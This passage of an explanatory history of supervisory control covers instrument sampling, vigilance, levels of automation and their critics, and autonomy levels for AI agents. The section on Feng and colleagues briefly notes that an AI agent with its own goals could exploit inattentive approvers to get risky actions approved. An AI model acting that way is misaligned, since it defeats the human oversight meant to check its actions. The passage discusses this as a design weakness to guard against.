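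Only three subjects performed each of the first four tasks, and only one performed the valve and digging tasks. Brooks himself was the most experienced subject. He had practised on manipulators for more than 200 hours and knew the system well. The four trained subjects had practised for an average of about 20 hours, and the two untrained subjects for three.

The comparison also left out the time needed to write a program for supervisory control, counting only the time to start the program and run it. Writing time matters little to someone who has to remove a hundred nuts, but for a task that comes up only once, manual control could be quicker overall even if the program runs faster.

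Finally, the experiment did not include a delay, which was the original reason for giving the remote machine its own control loop. Brooks and Sheridan had tested supervisory control under conditions that favoured manual control, with good communications and immediate feedback. They thought it fairly predictable that supervisory control would have a greater advantage with a delay or poorer sensing, but left those experiments for later. A delay would probably have hurt the one manual mode that had been faster, because it depended on force feedback, which Ferrell had already found could become unstable when it arrived late.

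## From 1964: how often a supervisor must look, and when attention fails

McCandlish decided when his subjects saw the screen, showing it for only 0.6 seconds in every 4.3. Supervisors in a cockpit or control room decide for themselves when to look, because they have more instruments than they can watch at once. This is called sampling: the observer looks at one source of information at a time, at intervals they choose. Engineers tried to calculate how often a supervisor needs to look at each instrument. Psychologists studied a different problem, known as vigilance, and asked why people who are already watching a display stop noticing what happens on it.

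### Two looks per cycle

John Senders, a psychologist, used communication engineering to work out how often a supervisor must look at an instrument. Suppose a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds. Someone who looks at it every ten seconds always sees it in the same place and may conclude that it isn't moving. To follow it, they must look at least twice per cycle. The movement of a real instrument combines many such swings, and the frequency of the fastest one is the signal's bandwidth, W. By the sampling theorem, an observer who looks 2W times a second has enough readings to reconstruct the whole signal.

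In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a 1966 report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues estimated that a look at an instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes there. Researchers can use this figure to calculate how much of an observer's time a set of dials will take.

| Bandwidth of the dial | Looks per second | Time from one look to the next | Share of the observer's time |
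|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 0.1 | 10 s | 4% |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.2 | 5 s | 8% |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.4 | 2.5 s | 16% |
| 0.4 Hz | 0.8 | 1.25 s | 32% |
| All four | 1.5 | | 60% |

If each look takes 0.4 seconds, an observer can make at most 2.5 looks a second and is fully occupied when the bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz. Adding a second 0.4 Hz dial to this panel would bring the total to 92 percent of the observer's time, but a further 0.2 Hz dial would bring it to 108 percent. NASA wanted to be able to make such estimates before anyone built a prototype.

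An observer who is busy 60 percent of the time can still miss things, because one dial may become due for a look while they are reading another. Senders and his colleagues therefore treated the dials like customers queuing for a single clerk. They hoped to use queueing theory to calculate how often two dials would need attention at once and how often the observer would miss something as a result.

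### What the observers did

Senders gathered his first data in 1954 and 1955 and published them in 1964. For an hour a day over 30 days, five students watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. According to Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, the number of looks per second at a dial was close to 0.05 + 2.44W, where W is the dial's bandwidth in hertz. The slope of 2.44 was a little steeper than the 2 predicted by the theory.

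The experiments for NASA fit the theory less well. Five high-school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The six bandwidths added up to 1.20 Hz, nearly a full load. In the first experiment, only three students provided usable data, because one dial failed during a fourth student's recording and the camera ran too fast during the fifth's. The three looked at the slowest dial more often than the theory required (0.22 times a second, against 0.06) and at the fastest dial less often (0.49 times a second, against 0.96).

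Some of this shortfall comes from how the study counted looks. The film showed when a student's eyes moved to another dial, but not when the student looked at the same dial twice in a row. Senders and colleagues corrected for these hidden repeats, which raised the slope from about 0.6 to 1.34. However, their correction assumed that observers chose the next dial at random, in proportion to its bandwidth, so it relied on part of the theory the experiment was meant to test.

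They also suggested that the students forgot the readings of the slow dials. In theory, an observer could go 10 to 15 seconds without checking the two slowest dials. An observer who forgets a reading sooner than that must check again early, which leaves less time for the fast dials.

Another possibility is that people can see both where a pointer is and how fast it is moving each time they look, in which case they would need only W looks a second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter noted that this could explain a slope shallower than 2, but not why the slope differed between the four-dial and six-dial experiments.

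### Looking again when the pointer is near the limit

The theorem is also about how often to sample a signal in order to reconstruct it, but the observers only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders and his colleagues acknowledged this, and explained that the looks had been proportional to bandwidth because every pointer swung about equally far and had the same limit. A pointer that almost never comes near its limit needs few looks, however fast it moves.

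The best time for the next look also depends on what the observer saw in the last one. Jerome Elkind, one of the report's authors, derived a rule for this. Suppose a signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and the observer has just read the value Y. Let ρ(τ) be the correlation between the signal now and the signal τ seconds later. The best forecast for that later moment is ρ(τ)Y, and its standard error is σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). If B is the limit, the observer should look again when

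$$\rho(\tau)\,Y + n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho(\tau)^2} = B$$

The number n depends on how much risk of missing a crossing the observer will accept. For a 1 percent risk, n is about 2.33.

For example, if the limit is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the correlation fades exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds, an observer who finds the pointer at its mean can wait 2.7 seconds before looking again. If the pointer is one standard deviation towards the limit, the observer can wait only 0.26 seconds. This is shorter than a single look, so they should not look away at all.

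Senders could not test this kind of conditional sampling because his equipment did not record the pointers' positions together with the eye movements. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter tested it with 86 students, who watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with the same bandwidths Senders used. The students pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed a line, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second.

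The average looking rates were very close to those of Senders's six-dial experiments, with an uncorrected slope of about 0.6, so their departure from the theory was not an accident of testing a few students. The students also sampled conditionally, looking more at a dial when its pointer was moving fast or was near the line. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away.

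Senders had thought that his theory applied only to experienced observers, who had learned how each signal behaved. The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, so they had learned almost nothing about the bandwidths. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested whether those students had been noticing the fast pointers in their peripheral vision. In half of the trials, 33 students could see only a circle slightly larger than one dial around the point they were looking at.

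Without peripheral vision, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, so the students looked at fast and slow dials almost equally often. Most of what had looked like a learned schedule was therefore a response to visible movement. The students also detected fewer of the crossings, 31.1 percent instead of 46.8 percent. Some of that drop may reflect greater caution, since they also wrongly pressed the spacebar only half as often, but caution does not explain the change in where they looked.

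The students did learn a little, and by the end of each one-minute trial they spent more of their time on the fast dials than at the start. Weeks of practice might produce the expectations Senders had in mind. A supervisor whose instruments are spread around a room, or show only numbers, gets less help from peripheral vision and depends more on those expectations.

### When looking has a cost

In Senders's basic theory, the observer looks as often as the signal requires, limited only by the time available. But looking also takes a supervisor away from other work. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long a supervisor should wait before looking again if each look carries a penalty. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available. He used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value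 of an observation before it is made.

A simplified model, which is not Sheridan's own, shows the trade-off. Each look costs C. Immediately after a look, the supervisor's information is fresh and there is no loss. The loss per second then grows steadily, at a rate L, until the next look. Over an interval T, the loss adds up to LT²/2, so the average cost per second is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{LT}{2}$$

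Frequent looking makes the first term large, and infrequent looking makes the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{L}}$$

If a look costs 1 unit and L is 0.02, the best interval is 10 seconds and the average cost is 0.2 units per second. Looking every 5 seconds or every 20 seconds raises the average cost to 0.25, so a supervisor whose interval is wrong by a factor of two incurs only 25 percent more. Because of the square root, the best interval also changes less than the costs do. If the cost of a look quadruples, the best interval only doubles.

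Sheridan and Rouse tested how close people come to the best strategy when predicting a randomly varying signal at their own pace. The payoff penalized both sampling and the squared error of the prediction. Several subjects consistently fell short of the best strategy, in particular by avoiding predicting far ahead even when they should have.

To find out why, Sheridan and Rouse worked out the conditions under which each subject's behaviour would have been closest to optimal, and compared them with the actual conditions. In the simplified model, someone who looks every 5 seconds when 10 would be best is acting as though the penalty for each look were a quarter of its actual size, or as though the loss grew four times as fast. This method measures the size of a person's error, but it cannot show whether the person has misjudged the penalty or the loss, distrusts their own predictions or dislikes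 waiting.

Some instruments also matter more than others. In a queueing model that Jaime Carbonell published in 1966, the observer looks at the instrument with the greatest risk, which depends on the chance that it has crossed its limit and how serious the consequences would be if it has. While the observer looks at one instrument, the risk grows on all the others.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

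Paul Fitts, who edited the 1951 report on air traffic control, and two colleagues had recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings. They took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray disagreed in a 1986 handbook chapter on monitoring and supervisory control, suggesting that the pilots may have looked at some instruments more often because their readings changed faster. Nobody could check this, because Fitts and his colleagues had not recorded the readings.

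Moray also argued for conditional sampling. An observer who sees that a reading is close to its limit will probably look again sooner than one who sees it at its average.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined these influences in the SEEV model, which they published in 2003. It predicts how likely someone is to look at a particular place from four factors:

- Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings.
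- Effort is how far the eyes or head must move to see it, which makes a look less likely.
- Expectancy is how often the observer expects something to change there. In Senders's experiments, bandwidth played this part.
- Value is how much it matters to notice a change, or how much it costs to miss one.

The dial experiments provide evidence that effort, as well as salience, affects where people look. In Eisma and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, and 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. The students neglected fast dials at the edges and looked too often at slow ones in the centre.

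The other factors are harder to separate. Fast pointers are more salient because they move more, and an observer may assume they are also more important. Neither Senders nor the Delft researchers varied value, so their experiments can't show how much it contributes.

Wickens and Jason McCarley used the model to advise designers to make important events stand out and to place close together the instruments that people need to look at often.

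### Mackworth's clock

These models describe where people look, but they do not explain why someone looking at the right place misses a signal. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study this during the Second World War, after radar operators on anti-submarine patrols had missed targets towards the end of their watches. He published his best-known experiment in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*.

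Mackworth's subjects watched a pointer move around a blank white clock face for two hours. It moved one step every second and took 100 steps to go round. About once in every 150 steps, or 12 times in each half-hour, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the subject had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention.

In the first half-hour, the 25 subjects missed 15.7 percent of the double jumps. In the next three half-hours they missed 25.8, 26.8 and 28.0 percent. This fall in the detection of rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it occurred between the first and second half-hours, so limiting the watch to an hour would not have prevented it.

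Mackworth also found that performance did not decline when subjects alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when they were told whether they had caught each signal. Telephoning subjects in the middle of the watch to ask them to do better restored their performance for a while.

Fitts and his colleagues therefore had some evidence when they doubted in 1951 that people would make good monitors. But Mackworth's subjects had no other work to do and no reason of their own to care about the clock. Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that people create the vigilance problem themselves by designing tasks that force others to watch displays that mean little to them.

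### Too little to do, or too much?

One explanation of the decrement is underload. Watching a clock provides so little stimulation that people become less alert and start thinking about something else. The other is depletion. Comparing each movement with the last, without a break, is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they can recover.

In *'Oops!'*, which supports the underload explanation, Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) asked people to press a key for every digit except 3. The task is monotonous, and people soon press the key without thinking. Those who had more lapses of attention in daily life pressed for the 3 more often, and they tended to speed up just before a mistake. However, people respond to nearly every digit in this task, the reverse of Mackworth's, so some may have noticed the 3 but been unable to stop their hand in time.

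The evidence for depletion comes from harder tasks. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that people became worse at telling signals from other events when they had to compare each event with something in memory and the events came quickly. If the only problem had been too little stimulation, a faster task should have helped.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed evidence that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards. During a watch, blood flow to the brain slows and people detect fewer signals, but blood flow does not slow when they look at the same display with no task to do.

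This shows that vigilance takes effort, which counts against the idea that people are merely idle. It does not prove that they run out of mental resources, because staying focused on something boring can be hard work even if nothing runs out. Mackworth's telephone call also counts against depletion, because a request to do better should not have restored the performance of subjects who had used up their resources.

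In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which a person has the same amount of attention throughout the watch but gradually loses control over where it goes, so more goes to unrelated thoughts and less to the task. This fits the phone call, which could redirect attention without replenishing it. It also explains why harder tasks suffer more, since they leave less attention to spare.

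Researchers disagree partly about what gets worse during a watch. People may become less able to tell a signal from an ordinary event (a loss of sensitivity) or less willing to report a signal when they are unsure (a change in bias). They may also stop paying attention for a moment and miss even an obvious signal. Any of these could lower the detection rate, so a lower rate alone does not show which one happened.

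McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied how easy the signals were to see so that they could separate loss of sensitivity, changes in bias and lapses of attention. Lapses affect even the easiest signals, while a change in bias mostly affects the doubtful ones. They compared the start and end of a watch in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. Two years later they repeated the approach online with Gyles and reported changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but did not report a change in sensitivity. Lapses and greater reluctance to respond are therefore the better-supported causes, and the depletion explanation loses some of its support if the loss of sensitivity is not reliable.

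### When the machine almost never fails

In the simplified cost model, the best interval between looks is longer for a more reliable machine. If failures happen at random and do damage at a steady rate until someone notices, L is the failure rate multiplied by the damage per second. Suppose the best interval is 10 seconds and the machine then becomes a hundred times more reliable. L falls by a factor of 100, and the best interval grows tenfold, to 100 seconds. The supervisor now notices a failure after an average of 50 seconds instead of 5, so each failure does ten times as much damage on average, but total damage falls because failures are much rarer.

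A supervisor can therefore be slow to notice a failure without having been careless, so later researchers who tried to measure complacency first needed to know how much checking was warranted.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows the failure rate and keeps looking at the right interval. An unplanned event in the NASA experiments suggests that people may not. During one student's recording, the fastest dial stopped moving. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, 6 times in the fifth and not at all in the tenth. She spent the saved time on the other five dials, although they didn't need the extra attention. Senders and colleagues compared this to the extinction of a learned response. This was only one person over ten minutes, but a supervisor who behaved the same way would stop checking a quiet instrument, even one that still mattered.

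In SEEV terms, a quiet instrument has low expectancy and may also have low salience. The supervisor looks at it only because of its value. A designer can help by making a failure salient, for example with an alarm, which does not depend on when the supervisor is due to look.

Vigilance research predicts that supervisors will miss some failures even when they are looking. Mackworth's signals came 24 times an hour, far more often than failures in most automated systems. Visual search studies suggest that people miss targets more often when targets are rarer. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

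The two explanations of the decrement lead to different advice for this supervisor. If underload is the cause, the supervisor needs more to do, such as useful work connected with the machine or practice failures at irregular times. If depletion is the cause, extra work could make things worse, and the supervisor needs breaks and a display that takes less effort to read. Feedback and rest both worked for Mackworth, but feedback is hard to provide when real failures are so rare. Practice failures would supply it, but they would also cause some false alarms, which the supervisor must learn not to dismiss.

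## From 1978: scales for dividing authority between person and computer

How closely a supervisor has to watch depends partly on how much authority the designer has given the computer. Looking away for a minute may do little harm if the computer waits for permission before it acts, but serious harm if it can act alone. In 1978 Sheridan and his MIT colleague William Verplank published a ten-level scale for describing the computer's authority.

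### Why the scale came from undersea work

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their 188-page report under a US Navy contract between March 1977 and June 1978. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, and death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. A crewed submersible needs a pressure hull and life support, so it costs far more than a similar vehicle operated from the surface.

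The arms of remotely operated machines were slow and clumsy compared with human hands, and operators could see little in murky water. Full automation suited tasks that were the same every time, but many undersea jobs varied, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do a one-off job alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured adding a modest amount of computing to remotely operated machines and leaving higher-level planning and decisions to people. They expected computers to take over some of the operator's functions in time, but thought this would make the remaining ones more demanding.

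The scale gave people a way to describe arrangements between full automation and none, at a time when many thought of a system as either automated or not. Critics later complained that it didn't help designers choose among those arrangements, but Sheridan and Verplank had not intended it to.

### The ten levels

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an order, at most | Finds the options, chooses one and gives the order |
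| 2 | Helps to list the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists the options and recommends one | Follows the recommendation or chooses something else |
| 4 | Selects one action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and carries it out unless stopped | Can stop it in time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Learns what happened |
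| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it determines that the person should know | May never find out |
| 10 | Determines whether to act at all, and whether to report it | Has no part in the decision |

Between levels 5 and 7, the supervisor loses the power to prevent an action. Suppose the computer on an undersea vehicle detects a low battery and selects a return to the surface. At level 5, the vehicle stays down until the supervisor approves. At level 6, the computer announces the return, and the vehicle rises unless the supervisor stops it. At level 7, the vehicle rises and the computer tells the supervisor afterwards.

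If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the vehicle stays on the seabed at level 5 but surfaces at level 6, as it would if the supervisor had agreed. At level 5, the battery may run out while the computer waits for an answer, so requiring approval isn't always safer.

A veto is only useful if the supervisor notices the computer's announcement in time. Suppose the announcement appears on a screen for 30 seconds, without an alarm, and the supervisor checks that screen every 100 seconds. The supervisor has a 30 percent chance of seeing it before the computer acts, and may still need time to understand it. In the 1978 wording, the person had "plenty of time" to stop the action. A widely quoted version from 2000 changed this to a restricted time.

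The scale matches the "loop" phrases only roughly, with the person in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop somewhere above that. At level 7, for example, a supervisor can't prevent the action that the computer has just reported but may be able to switch the machine off before the next one. Matching the two is also a later reading, since Anderson and Fort found no printed use of "on the loop" before 2000.

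The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz divide weapons in a similar way, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*. They call a missile that needs a person's permission to fire "human in the loop" and a machine that picks and attacks targets alone "human out of the loop". They put automatic defensive weapons, such as anti-missile batteries, in between. This in-between category resembles the middle of the 1978 scale, but that doesn't show that the phrases came from the scale.

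*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by Noel Sharkey, adapts levels of control from human-machine research. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. He accepted arrangements in which a person must approve each attack after proper deliberation, but rejected giving a person only a short time to veto an attack, because that leaves the person no time for doubt.

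### Sharing and trading control

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when one hands a task over completely to the other. For example, an operator who pulled on SUPERMAN's manual control to stop a program traded control back from the computer.

When a person and a computer share control, the computer can extend what the person can do or relieve them by making the work easier. For example, it might steady an undersea vehicle against the current while the operator works with the vehicle's arm. When they trade control, the computer can back up the person by taking over if they fail, or replace them on that task.

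Shared control is hard to place on the ten-level scale. Some cars, for example, apply a gentle force to the steering wheel to stay in their lane while the driver steers. The car and the driver both act continuously, so the driver never approves or vetoes a particular action.

Researchers still disagree about whether shared or traded control is better for cars. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated this among themselves. One argued that sharing control through forces on the steering wheel could avoid many of the known problems of automation, and another argued that trading control would do more for road safety. They agreed in the end that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones.

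### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also can't describe a system that gathers information automatically but leaves every decision to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels mostly describe the deciding stage.

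TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, is a good example.

| Stage | What happens | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude | High |
| Analysing | It calculates how soon another aircraft could come too close | High |
| Deciding | It selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it to the crew | Medium, about level 4 on the 1978 scale |
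| Acting | The pilot flies the manoeuvre | Low |

Airlines train pilots to follow the advice at once, so pilots have the authority to choose but hardly any time to do so. A designer can't always change one stage without affecting the others. On some newer airliners, for example, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. This raises the level of automation at the acting stage, but it also changes the decision stage, because the aircraft will now climb unless the pilot disconnects the autopilot.

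Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work instead of just replacing it, and can create new work in coordinating with the machine. A designer using their model would therefore choose a level of automation for each stage and first consider its effects on people, such as their workload. Next would come the automation's reliability and the harm a bad decision or action could do. For air traffic control, they accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but recommended a low level for high-risk decisions.

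### The dispute over levels

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who design robots and software to work alongside people, object to the idea of levels. They argue that a scale describes how to divide the work, but the harder problem is how the person and machine will depend on each other while doing it. Each must be able to observe, predict and influence what the other does.

Two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how well they inform the supervisor. For example, two planning programs might both wait for approval, which puts them at level 5, but the first shows the supervisor its alternatives and the data behind them, while the second shows only an "approve" button. The supervisor has the same authority over both but can make an informed decision only with the first.

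Johnson and his colleagues recommend going through a job step by step instead. For each step, designers list who could do it, who could help and what information the participants would need from each other. They can then build in ways to share that information and give that help, including ways for the person to help the machine when it can do most of a step but not all of it.

In 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS had advised the airliner's crew to climb, but the air traffic controller, who did not know about that advice, instructed them to descend. They followed the controller and hit the cargo aircraft, whose crew were descending on the advice of their own TCAS. Grading the system stage by stage would not have revealed that the controller didn't know what TCAS had advised.

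David Kaber, an engineer, defended levels of automation in a position paper. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which he wrote with Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, had explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Kaber conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results and that the models might not describe how people behave in complex systems. But he considered levels useful to designers and didn't want to discard them before researchers had something better. He wanted finer levels, and models that also accounted for teamwork and trust. He also noted that the engineering body SAE had adopted levels for automated driving.

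Jamieson and Skraaning study operators in realistic nuclear control room simulators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they replied that the lack of an alternative was no reason to keep a model that predicts poorly. They also doubted that finer levels would improve the predictions, since the concept itself might be at fault.

Jamieson and Skraaning based much of their case on a 2014 review that combined 18 experiments. Only four of these had tested people other than students, and Jamieson and Skraaning added one of their own, with licensed nuclear plant operators. They then looked at the rank correlation between the level of automation and how well people did their main task in normal conditions. A value of 1 means performance improved with each higher level, and −1 means it got worse with each.

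| Participants | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1 |
| Military personnel working outside their own specialism | −0.816 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 |

These results give designers little guidance, but they don't show that the level of automation makes no difference. The method ranked two levels differently only if the difference between them was statistically significant, so a study could produce a zero simply because it had too few participants. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method.

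They also reported that some practitioners had tried levels and given them up. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had first defined strict levels for their pilots. The airlines dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on separately, in combinations that don't form a single order. At a workshop for drilling engineers in 2014, a speaker who had been reviewing levels with colleagues asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

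When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they faced questions that the levels did not address. They needed to know whether the crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. They were also wary of SAE's driving levels, which left out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance even though these also control the car.

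This evidence counts mainly against using levels to predict how well people will perform. A scale can still help to state clearly a rule that a person must approve an action, because such a rule does not involve predicting performance.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objected to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) proposed measuring them separately, so that designers could aim for high levels of both. A modern camera, for instance, focuses and sets the exposure automatically, but the photographer composes the picture and can override either setting.

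Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, tried to clear up some of the confusion by distinguishing several ideas that the research literature often used together. The level of automation is how much the computer does, and allocation authority is the power to decide who does what.

Suppose two aircraft are flying on identical autopilots. In one, only the pilot can change what the autopilot does. In the other, the automation is adaptive, so the computer can take over more of the work when it detects that the pilot is overloaded. The level of automation is the same in both until that happens, but the pilot has less authority in the second aircraft, which conflicts with the principle that a person should always have the final say. Sheridan's distinctions can describe this difference, but they don't resolve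 Johnson and Bradshaw's objection, because a designer can know who has authority without knowing what information that person will need.

### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks, for example by searching the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed grading them by what the user still has to do.

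| Level and user's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | Approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edits the plan, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
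| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies something it needs, such as a password |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the activity logs, and can only switch the agent off |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, they described one imaginary agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent had the same AI model and tools, and the user made the same request for help understanding how generative AI had affected the US economy. As a collaborator, the user might analyse the data while the agent read reports. As an approver, the user would see the agent's plan, but the agent would not ask for comments on it.

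They also distinguished autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

The 1978 scale describes how a person and a computer handle one decision, while Feng and colleagues describe how the two relate over a whole task. Their approver is in the loop for a consequential action, as at level 5 of the 1978 scale, but not for the many smaller choices the agent makes. None of their levels is based on level 6 of that scale, where the computer announces an action and gives the person time to veto it. Their collaborator can take back control partway through a task. The 1978 levels don't cover this, but the idea of trading control does.

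Feng and colleagues saw weaknesses in relying on an approver. Users who have stopped paying attention may approve everything, and an agent with its own goals could exploit this to get risky actions approved. The agent must also recognise which actions are consequential, so if it misjudges one, the user may never be asked about it. Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever makes the request, which may be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level may have no person in the loop.

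They suggested that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. To find that level, testers would first let the agent try a set of tasks alone, then give it more and more help until it reached a required score. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5. This test fits poorly with their argument that autonomy is separate from capability, because it mainly measures how much help an agent needs. A very capable agent could pass it alone even if its developer had designed it to ask for approval at every step.

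*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' own AI agents by risk, adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But they had warned that the risk may hardly differ between adjacent levels. For example, an agent that can earn money by itself at level 5 is about as risky as one at level 4 that needs only a click of approval to do the same.

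Other researchers grade AI agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes scales based on the user's role from those based on the agent's role or performance. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also has five levels, but it specifies separately who can carry out a task, who can divide it into parts, who can start it, and who can change how the person and AI work together. It also roughly matches each level to the scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea machines.

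## From 1979: what operators lose when automation does the work

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The reactor had already shut down automatically, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument showed a high water level. The operators concluded that there was too much water in the system and cut back the pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

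The automation had responded correctly, and the people who overrode it had all the authority they needed but did not know what state the plant was in. Scales like Sheridan and Verplank's describe that authority, but not whether a person knows enough to use it well.

There were similar worries about cockpits. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were so absorbed by a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and the airliner crashed in the Everglades. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, gave the accident as an example of tunnel vision among people supervising automation.

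Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA asked whether such accidents pointed to a general problem. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), they doubted that giving a task to an automatic device instead of a person always makes the whole system safer. They saw some reason to think that cockpit automation had already passed its optimum, and they complained that designers had few guidelines for deciding what to automate. *Human factors of flight-deck automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues, reports on a workshop that NASA and the aviation industry held on the same question.

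### Who notices a failure first?

A pilot flying by hand is busier than one watching an autopilot, but also feels how the aircraft responds. Two experiments had produced opposite results on which pilot would notice a fault sooner. Laurence Young reported in 1969 that people monitoring a tracking task took two to five times as long to detect a change in the machine as people controlling it. Arye Ephrath found that pilots in a simulated landing detected failures faster, and missed fewer, in the part of the flying the autopilot handled.

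Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, tried to find out why. Five student pilots used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched a simulated autopilot do it. Normally the stick mostly controlled the cursor's speed. In a "failure", the stick suddenly began to control mostly acceleration, which makes a machine much harder to steer. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not noticed after six seconds, the system began returning to normal.

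All five students responded more slowly when monitoring, but they caught more of the failures. With no other task to do, they detected on average about 69 percent as monitors and 48 percent as controllers, with slightly more false alarms as monitors. Responding quickly to half of the failures is not obviously better than responding more slowly to two-thirds of them. But real failures don't usually disappear after six seconds, so a controller who missed one at first would often have had a second chance.

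Wickens and Kessel thought the controllers detected failures faster because they could feel their own hands adapting. After a failure, the controllers began to move the stick faster, often before they reported that anything was wrong. This adaptation also kept the cursor closer to the target, leaving less error to see on the screen, which might explain why controllers missed more failures. A later test fit this explanation less well. According to Gawron, the two researchers compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that didn't. They had expected the loss of resistance to impair detection, but it did not.

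They also suggested why Ephrath had found the opposite. The failures in his experiment pushed the aircraft off course without changing how it responded to the controls, so pilots could feel little sign of them through the controls. His pilots were also much busier. In 1981 William Rouse proposed that controlling a machine helps people notice failures only if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and that otherwise it just adds to their work.

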